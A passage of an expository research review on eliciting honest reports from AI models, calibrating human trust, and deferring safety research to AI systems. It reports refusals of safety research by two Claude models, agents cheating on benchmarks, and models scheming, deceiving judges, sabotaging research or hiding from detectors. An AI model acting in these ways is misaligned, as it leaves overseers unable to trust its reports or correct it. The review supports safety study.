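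- Penalise computing time. A translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But looking things up in a huge predictor could still take longer than reasoning as a person would.
- Penalise use of the predictor's final steps. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, whereas a simulator needs the finished video. But suppose a thief has already disabled the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, and a reporter that stops at the earliest sign of either will say "yes" too soon.
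- Penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. But it could include a test that recognises the one predictor it should work with, and talk nonsense when attached to any other.
- Penalise inconsistent answers across situations. A simulator may report one theft and deny a nearly identical one that the camera happened to miss. But a reporter could also learn to make its false answers look consistent.

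These counterexamples show that each proposal could fail, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable models became. They thought a penalty on computing time might still work with the right training data, especially if combined with checks for consistency. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but their theorem does not rule out methods that use a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

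### Probes for truth

The simplest such method is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the thousands of numbers in a model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using statements they have labeled true or false, so that the total is high for the true ones and low for the false ones.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can be ambiguous in the same way as a reporter. In a small game, a model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded an open model, Gemma-2-9B, for playing this way until it lied to every rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. With rivals they are opposites, so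 a probe that scores s at detecting the truth scores exactly 1 − s at detecting the rewarded answer.

The probe scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same internal activity. Without the second result, someone might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

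The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the prompt, which stated the bit. When models had to infer the bit, none of Jayabahu's versions lied reliably, so the harder case remains unresolved. In another test, on a Llama model instructed to deceive, two probes both classified every new ally conversation correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. A probe can therefore pass every check on honest cases and still get the dishonest ones backwards.

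The remedy is to include labeled cases in which the truth and its rival explanations would lead to different labels. For the vault, that would mean correctly labeled videos of undetectable thefts, which people can't supply.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally don't work on tasks other than those they were trained on, because the pattern that separates right from wrong answers differs from task to task. Models process text in successive layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on the fourth to tenth layers were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but mislabeled almost all of them once "not" was added. Probes on the middle layers didn't have this problem.

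Probes may detect truth more reliably in the internal states of larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but on all six in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes can fail in a 70-billion-parameter model too. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but none of them detected lies that the model told to please a user. A probe trained on every kind of lie at once worked well on all of them, which suggests that a general signal of truth exists, but finding it required labeled examples of each kind.

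Training the model can also make a probe less reliable. Jayabahu cites one study in which the average score of probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the rewards had nothing to do with the probe. Jayabahu's argument might explain such results, but Jayabahu doesn't show that it does.

### Turning internal activity into text

More recent tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, developed at Anthropic, which uses two copies of a model. One writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to grade the descriptions. In tests of Claude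 Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated without mentioning it.

The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can reconstruct the activity, and doesn't directly reward true ones. A description could therefore contain a false statement that the second copy ignores or has learned to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, which is possible for a few important cases but not every answer.

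In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason Lindsey gives is that people may learn less and less from reading what models write. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

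A warning from a monitor of the model's internal states is a good reason to trust an answer less. The absence of a warning justifies more trust only to the extent that the monitor has caught known cases of dishonesty.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also reward a model for being honest about its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward.

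In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, regardless of their actual length. In its confession, the model stated that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of breaches it confessed to depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 91 percent if the model broke them in half of the cases, but only 56 percent if it did so in a tenth.

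In another experiment, OpenAI used a weaker model to judge a model's answers and confessions. The model got better at fooling the judge with its answers while their accuracy fell, as happens in debate training without a critic. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every breach. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge. This result is relevant when no one can check the answers, because the judge didn't need to know whether an answer was right for the confessions to improve. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on a fairly small scale.

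Confessions cover only what a model can recognise in its own conduct. In most of the missed cases, the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that honestly applies a wrong theory to a research question has nothing to confess, even though its answer is wrong.

### From tested honesty to untested honesty

When researchers know what information a model has, they can test its honesty by comparing that information with what the model reports. They can hide a fact in a prompt, provoke misconduct, or have a person stage a theft that others would miss. The tests have to include cases in which the honest answer differs from the most convincing one, because a model that just says what people would believe passes all the others.

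For a question that nobody can check, the user then has to assume that the honesty persists. Suppose that when a model honestly reports 90 percent, it is right 90 percent of the time, and that when it reports what people would believe instead, its "90 percent" answers are right only 30 percent of the time. If a share h of its "90 percent" reports are honest, the user should expect such answers to be right at the rate

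0.9h + 0.3(1 − h)

This is 87 percent if h is 0.95 and 60 percent if h is 0.5. Tests can estimate h only on questions that someone can check, and h may be lower on the rest if the model can tell them apart. The 0.9 also comes from checked questions, so users could trust even a perfectly honest model too much on a subject where it doesn't know how often it errs.

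## How people set their trust when they cannot check

A model's confidence figure can calibrate trust only if people respond to it sensibly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people work through 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI adviser, to see what happens when the figure is misleading. For each puzzle, people answered alone, saw advice given with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The adviser was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its advice on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and was mismatched on seven.

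Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was fitting and by 2 points when its confidence was misleading. People would show much the same pattern if they accepted confident advice and ignored hesitant advice. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. Participants rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but rated advice with fitting confidence only slightly above advice with misleading confidence (2.21 against 2.09).

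### Explanations and visible reasoning

Many AI systems now show reasoning along with the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages people to defer. Text that reads like a person thinking makes the system look capable of judgement, and people defer if they also believe that it knows more than they do. The visible steps may not match the process that produced the answer. The paper has no experiment of its own, but it cites a medical study in which explanations contradicted known facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

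*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the effect of explanations on people who could follow them but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. High-school graduates judged AI answers to eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25.

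| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The table supports a milder claim, since full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could move it by 10 points either way. More worryingly, when participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, and 44 percent of the accepted answers were wrong.

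An explanation can also discourage people from checking a source they could have read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three science news articles. On average, 70 percent of the answers were right. One group could read the whole article, another saw three passages picked by a search program, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. Irons and colleagues told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that model to justify the answer.

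| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If people accept a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

accepted = 0.7a + 0.3b

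correct judgements = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

and subtracting gives b = (accepted − correct + 0.3) / 0.6. People who saw the AI explanation accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers, yet their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because most answers were right. They were also about as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

### Agreement, reputation and convenience

People also look for agreement between sources. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a table of data. Participants could use an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table viewer and a chart builder. Twelve of them trusted the AI more when the tools agreed and less when they conflicted. But both AI tools ran on GPT-4.1, so comparing them was more like asking one source twice. Charts that participants built from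 the data were better evidence, and ten participants treated them as decisive.

Thinh and colleagues had planted six claims whose status they knew. Participants judged 76 percent of these correctly and the automatic check 71 percent, but on the misleading claims the figures were only 52 and 41 percent. One of the six couldn't be settled from the data. Five people gave a verdict on it, and three recognised the problem. The automatic check gave a definite verdict each time, with no hint that the question was open. Five verdicts are very few, but this case matters most for uncheckable questions.

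Experienced researchers rely on reputation. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 of them, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while using AI tools to find and summarise literature. All 15 used social cues, such as whether they knew an author, where a paper had appeared and how often others had cited it. Eight also re-checked details such as names, dates and citations by hand, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks. Social cues are reasonable evidence about a cited paper, but not about whether the AI summarised it faithfully or missed a better one, and newcomers to a field don't recognise the names.

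Others say they would skip the checking. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, who had used a system that drafts literature reviews for about 15 minutes. Asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 people (35 percent) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust it more, though nobody had finished a review. People may act differently when a review will carry their own name. The system requires users to approve each stage, but one click is enough, so a record of approvals isn't evidence that anyone checked.

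### Four measures that need no answer key

Most of these studies could separate good trust from bad because the researchers knew the answers. A researcher who doesn't know the answers can still make four comparisons.

One way to test whether trust is warranted is to make the system worse in a known way and see whether trust falls, as Jacovi's definition of warranted trust suggests. Many users' trust probably would not fall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, depending on the group, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21 percent.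 Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case.

The size of a drop in confidence is informative too. If a researcher reverses a random quarter of a system's yes-or-no answers, the earlier formula implies that a user whose confidence starts at 0.8 should end at 0.65. If the user ends at 0.75, the researcher can tell without an answer key that at least one of the two confidence levels is wrong. But a user who goes from 0.95 to 0.725 passes this test even if the original answers were right only 70 percent of the time.

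A researcher can also compare fields in which the system's reliability is known to differ. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a field experiment that gave management consultants some tasks within the AI's abilities and others beyond them. Users whose trust is sensitive to reliability should rely on the system less for the tasks beyond its abilities. This comparison shows whether users rank the fields correctly, but they could do so and still trust the system too much in both. The difference in reliability must also have been measured on questions whose answers have been checked, and it may not hold for the rest.

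A third comparison varies the quality of the evidence separately from its polish. Researchers can replace an answer's citations with random ones even if nobody knows whether the answer is right. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, which suggests that some of them noticed. They trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase their trust further. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does the same with reasoning, separately varying whether it is correct and how confident it sounds. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) credited AI answers for clear explanations and an objective tone, and many had settled views about AI before reading anything.

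This comparison can't show whether people give the evidence the right weight. A genuine citation may not support the claim, and a right answer may come with a bad citation. The comparison also requires someone to know which evidence is better, which is easy with random citations but hard with two arguments about an open question.

Finally, researchers can record how much people choose to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system less made more use of the evidence. Researchers still need to observe what people do, because it can differ from the trust they report. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model when they used the interface, but they did not rely on the model's answers significantly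 less.

Lack and colleagues cite a finding that less than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the sources. Whether that is too few depends on the stakes and on the system's reliability, p. Suppose a check costs k, catches a share d of errors, and an error that gets through costs L. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × d × L > k

If a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and an uncaught error wastes five hours, checking saves time on average unless the system is right more than about 96 percent of the time. A user who knows these figures and skips the check is acting as if the system is at least that accurate. A researcher can therefore infer a minimum level of trust from the user's behaviour, but can't tell whether that much trust is justified.

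A person could do well on all four comparisons and still overtrust the system in every field. Suppose the system is right 70 percent of the time in one field and 55 percent in another, while a user's confidence in it is 95 percent and 85 percent. The user trusts it less and checks more in the weaker field, and loses confidence when someone degrades the answers or the citations. These changes are all in the right direction, but the user's confidence is still 25 to 30 points too high. Failing the comparisons is more informative than passing them, because trust that stays the same whatever happens to the system or its evidence can match the system's reliability only by luck.

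### Applying results from marked questions to open-ended use

The usual alternative is to test people on questions with known answers. This measures their level of trust on those questions, but applying the result to open-ended use requires assuming that people behave the same way there, as well as making assumptions about the system.

Suppose people behave exactly as they did when Palod and colleagues showed them the full reasoning, accepting 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

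0.75p / (0.75p + 0.54(1 − p))

This is 58 percent if the system is right half the time, as in the experiment, 93 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time, and 37 percent if it is right 30 percent of the time. So even if we knew exactly how users behave, we couldn't tell how well placed their trust is on questions where we don't know how often the system is right.

People may behave differently in open-ended use than they do in these experiments. Feedback made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and open-ended use often provides none. Participants may also be able to check more of a test than it seems. When Palod and colleagues showed people only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80 percent of cases correctly, compared with 47 percent for those who couldn't solve the problem. Irons and colleagues found little difference between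 their groups on simple facts, such as where a study took place. The AI explanation raised acceptance most for answers that combined information from across an article, which are closer to what people ask for in open-ended use.

Experiments often pay for correct judgements and include many wrong AI answers, which may make people unusually careful. Overtrust could therefore be worse in practice than in experiments. It could also be milder, since Irons and colleagues expect professionals who care about the result to be less inclined to accept an AI explanation than the paid volunteers in their study were.

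Researchers can partly test whether people treat AI answers the same way in an experiment as at work by recording, in both settings, the measures that need no answer key. If people open the source for 60 percent of answers in the experiment and 5 percent at work, the experiment's acceptance rates probably don't describe their work. If people check equally often and respond the same way to random citations in both settings, they more plausibly treat the answers alike, but the system's error rate on the open-ended questions is still unknown.

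## Deciding whether to hand AI safety research to AI

AI systems already do some of the research meant to make later systems safe, and several researchers expect them to take over most of it. A developer would then rely on one system's judgment that another, more capable system is safe to use. Nobody would have a known correct answer to check that judgment against, and a mistake might be impossible to correct.

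### The safety verdict as a probability

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a chain of systems. Copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers to make its successor, Agent N+1, safe. Their research leads to an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, and one of its jobs is to help assess Agent N+2. At each step, people do less of the research. The assessment might be a formal report, a collection of test results or one person's opinion, but the plan works only if the assessment is calibrated as well as reassuring.

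If the assessments are calibrated, one in a hundred of the systems given a 99 percent chance of not scheming is in fact scheming. No developer will build enough systems to measure this rate, and a short run of successes would be weak evidence, as with any rare disaster. A scheming system that behaves well until it has more power would also be recorded as a success. Since past outcomes can't justify much trust in the assessment, that trust has to come from the research behind it.

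Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case in which no agent is scheming and the research looks convincing, but the assessment is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first system in the chain might already be scheming and sabotage the research, or the researchers might find no way to make the next system safe and know that they had failed.

### Errors that reviewers miss

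AI agents can already do safety research that has a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used benchmarks to measure whether an agent's training method had reduced a bad behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program scored the models they trained. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they found cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating the monitoring missed. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that it would score better by chance, while others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a step that broke the rules. People also had to choose the benchmarks well, because methods that agents tuned against a single benchmark did not generalise.

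A safety assessment also needs judgements that benchmarks can't settle. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a hard-to-supervise task and point out that scientists have often judged such questions badly. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

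Safety researchers may not get the same chance to learn from a failed prediction. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by Charlie Griffin for colleagues at the institute, suggests that their field may lack tasks whose outcomes safely provide feedback. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), contrasts this with research on making systems more capable, where a developer whose training run fails loses time and money and tries again. A flawed argument that a system is safe could lead to a catastrophe.

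Human researchers also make undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to spot:

1. Developers train agents to win human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not look for them.
3. Agents that share weights and training data are more likely than separate people to be wrong together.
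4. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and more results mean more hidden connections between them.
5. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

A made-up example shows how the first problem could mislead a reviewer. Suppose a batch of research contains 50 easy errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 50 hard ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, the next batch contains 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones, and reviewers catch 9 and miss 41. The number of errors they catch has fallen by 82 percent, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18 percent.

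One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expected people to notice that AI research often contains errors and to give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift people's views only as much as thousands of human-written ones. An assessment built this way could be well calibrated but give the developer little information, as when the forecaster gave every cardinal a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. The developer would lose most of the benefit of the research but avoid a disastrous mistake. However, giving each paper less weight isn't enough if many are wrong for the same reason.

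### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose ten papers each conclude that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and each had a 20 percent chance of reaching that conclusion even if the agent is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss the scheming is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and every paper would miss the scheming if it were false, the chance that all ten would miss it is at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a shared assumption, in which the papers all accept the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

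Reviewers could not discover this by checking the papers one at a time. Each paper can still have a 20 percent chance of error overall, if it errs 11 percent of the time when the assumption is true (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2). The difference appears only when someone combines them:

| Number of papers | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
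| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When the papers share an assumption, those after the second add almost no evidence. Suppose the agent initially seemed as likely to be scheming as not, and every paper would clear an agent that isn't scheming. Ten reassuring papers then leave a 9 percent chance of scheming (0.1 / 1.1). A developer who treated the papers as independent would put the chance at one in ten million, too low by a factor of nearly a million.

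The 10 percent is a judgement that nobody can check. Researchers can measure how often agents are wrong together on questions with known answers, but this won't reveal an assumption that fails only for a new kind of system. For example, Agent N+1 might learn to steer its own training (gradient hacking), and every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues compared the problem to the financial models that banks used before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlation between mortgage defaults using data from a period when house prices had only risen, so the models failed together when prices fell.

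Checking pairs of papers for shared errors can also miss the problem. With three papers, for example, there might be four equally likely cases: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Each paper is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of an eighth.

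An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people had fewer connections to consider, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large collection found, and scoring them by how well a second agent can predict the collection's conclusions from them. Computing that score doesn't require knowing whether the conclusions are true, so an error that runs through the whole collection would carry over into the summary. They think debate doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another.

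### When waiting is also risky

A developer may not be able to wait until researchers solve these problems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers a developer that has only months to decide whether to defer to AI systems, meaning to let them do nearly all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers, and choosing a strategy. He thinks deferring in a rush poses huge risks and more time would be much better. But he expects human work to become too slow to compete, and other developers may be less careful.

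For Greenblatt, the decision depends on whether deferring is better than the alternatives. A developer can therefore have good reason to rely on a system that it doesn't trust much, like the customer who follows a distrusted bank adviser. Suppose the developer thinks that deferring today has a 70 percent chance of going well and that six more months of testing would raise this to 80 percent. There is a probability r that a reckless rival will get there first in those months, and that outcome would go well only 30 percent of the time. The chance that waiting goes well is

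0.8(1 − r) + 0.3r

which is 70 percent when r is 0.2. If the rival is more likely than that to win the race, the developer should defer now, even though it expects a 30 percent chance of disaster. Calibration still affects the choice. If the true chance of success today is 50 percent, and the other figures are right, the developer should wait unless r is above 0.6.

Greenblatt doesn't claim to know how to estimate these probabilities. He says it could even make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming if there were almost no time left. He also thinks developers shouldn't delay much over failures they would notice before serious harm, since people could keep working alongside the AI systems and take back control.

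He suggests deferring to systems that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, but not to much more capable ones, because he expects scheming to become more likely as capability grows. Top experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but he thinks this matters less than it seems. He thinks any of several well-known researchers with very different opinions would have good enough judgement, and that their mistakes would mostly cause delays.

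Carlsmith sets the same standard for what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that does safety research at or above the level of top experts. People could still oversee the system by evaluating its research and stepping in when they saw a problem. Carlsmith also asks who decides which research counts as top-level, because experts disagree about what good safety research is. The standard is therefore easier to apply to programming than to strategy, where experts would be judging the system by their own opinions.

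### Judging the research and judging the researcher

People can evaluate a piece of research directly, or they can evaluate the process that produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and uses an example to show how the first depends on the second. A detective hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect called Bob, and believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager who is good at finding an employee's honest mistakes may still miss a fault that the employee deliberately hid.

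Output-focused evaluation works better for some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about work that researchers can check with experiments or mathematics. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. Philosophy is his main example, and some safety research is similar, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy. A safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine the results of many experiments into one estimate of risk.

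His plan is to automate the experimental research first, and then use a great deal of it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. Agents could, for example, run these tests:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then see whether people who missed the mistakes can find them with AI help.
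- Build a simulated society whose future the researchers can reveal by running the program, then see whether AI help improves people's predictions about it.

Greenblatt also suggests testing the system itself. Researchers could remove a well-understood field's results from its training data, then ask it to make progress in that field. They could also see whether it can reproduce research that organisations finished but never published. A more direct test would be to let it work on a real project for a fifth of the time it would have after researchers defer to it. If it would have five months and works 50 times as fast as a person, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work.

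The trial helps only if someone can judge the result. Greenblatt sees this as the main difficulty, because checking several years of conceptual work might also take experts years. He proposes measuring how a system's behaviour on hard tasks changes as researchers vary the quality of supervision during training, the difficulty of the tasks and their length. If the system does almost as well after poor supervision as after good supervision, that is some evidence that it will also do well where good supervision is impossible.

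Greenblatt's tests extend the experiments on easy and hard questions to honesty and effort. They need a similar bridging assumption, that the pattern continues where no one can measure it. He doesn't expect the tests to provide high assurance, but he thinks a developer with no time left could still use them to choose between bad options.

### Trustworthiness that improves itself

The first system in the chain doesn't have to be perfect if each system makes the next one more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the region where this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". A system in it is honest and careful enough to notice its own weaknesses, work on them and avoid building a successor it can't vouch for. People can keep making decisions for a while in areas where it is still weak, such as strategy. Given a good starting point and about a month's lead over outside dangers, he puts the chance that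 the systems manage the risks successfully at perhaps more than 90 percent. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but says it's unclear how it works or how easily a developer could reach it.

Joshua Clymer made a similar proposal in 2025, which Bowkis and colleagues mention as an inspiration for the plan they examine. Clymer compares AI agents with the human overseers they would replace, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of false alarms. Handing over improves safety if the agents are at least as capable and trustworthy as the overseers. Clymer calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use in every way that matters for safety.

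Clymer gives several arguments that agents could meet this standard. The agents might be aligned, watch one another closely enough that none could misbehave unnoticed, or have incentives to behave well. Another argument relies on something like a random audit. Agents that imitate leading safety researchers spend the equivalent of several years studying whether the developer should hand over safety research, and people read samples of their logs. A separate team plants sabotage in the logs to test whether the checks catch it. If the imitation is faithful, more human research would add little, and the developer can follow the agents' conclusion.

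A commenter asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI system to report good ones. The commenter imagined an organisation that believes human-level AI is decades away and holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong. The judges always give the prize to an essay arguing that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI system trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them instead of telling them they were mistaken.

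Clymer replied by proposing small steps. An AI system that faithfully imitates a top researcher for three months of work helps create one that can do six months, which helps create one that can do a year, and so on, so each system has to handle only a small change in the task. Seven doublings lead from three months to 32 years. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of spoiling the system's judgement, all seven would go well about 70 percent of the time. Clymer hopes for better odds because each generation would find and repair the faults of the last, as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the centre after a small push. Clymer doesn't know whether this is true.

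Other commenters doubted the steps themselves, arguing that many agents working for three months can't always replace one working for six, because some reasoning has to happen in sequence and each agent can pass on only part of what it has understood. Clymer answered that the chain was only an illustration and that developers would more likely train agents on checkable tasks and then adjust them on harder ones. This again raises the disputed question of whether skill transfers from checkable tasks to harder ones.

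Clymer's last reply is more promising. Developers would train agents to imitate how people improve their opinions, not the opinions they hold now. They would check whether a system revises its answers given new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. Researchers could test this on settled questions by revealing the evidence in stages, so they wouldn't need to know the answer to the question that matters. But for safety research they would still have to decide which responses to evidence are reasonable, and the contest judges would have thought their own were.

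### What would change the decision

The authors rely on different kinds of trust, so different evidence would change their minds:

| Author | What trust rests on | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Bowkis and colleagues | A calibrated probability, warranted by research whose shared errors people understand | Agents correctly predict related events, reproduce finished research they haven't seen, and catch errors that a test team has hidden in a collection of papers |
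| Greenblatt | Extrapolation from tests, weighed against the danger of waiting | Good behaviour that hardly depends on the quality of supervision, and the time left before other dangers arrive |
| Clymer | Behaviour in tests that represents behaviour in use, compared with that of human overseers | Signs that a system fakes good behaviour, or planted sabotage that gets past the checks |
| Carlsmith | Checks on the research combined with evidence about the system that produced it | Experiments in which AI help lets non-experts recover known answers, and any sign of scheming |

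Evidence of scheming would matter to all these authors, because a scheming system can choose its results on the other tests. Greenblatt assumes that developers have dealt with scheming by other means before they rely on his tests, and Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents aren't scheming. Clymer treats detecting it as the main unsolved problem. Carlsmith thinks early systems capable of top-level safety research might not scheme. If they did, he would first look for another plan, such as slowing development, and would use their research only under tight controls and where people could check it thoroughly.

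Current tests offer limited reassurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do some of the research. These models are now several generations old, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work.

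If developers find signs of scheming and train the model until a detector stops raising the alarm, the model may have stopped scheming or learned to hide it. Clymer suggests keeping a second detector out of training and using it to see which of these happened. Researchers can try this on models in which they have planted a hidden goal, because they know the right answer. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues that used such a model to compare ways of auditing. For a goal that nobody planted, the developer has to assume that the second detector works as well as it did in the experiment and that the model hasn't learned to fool both.
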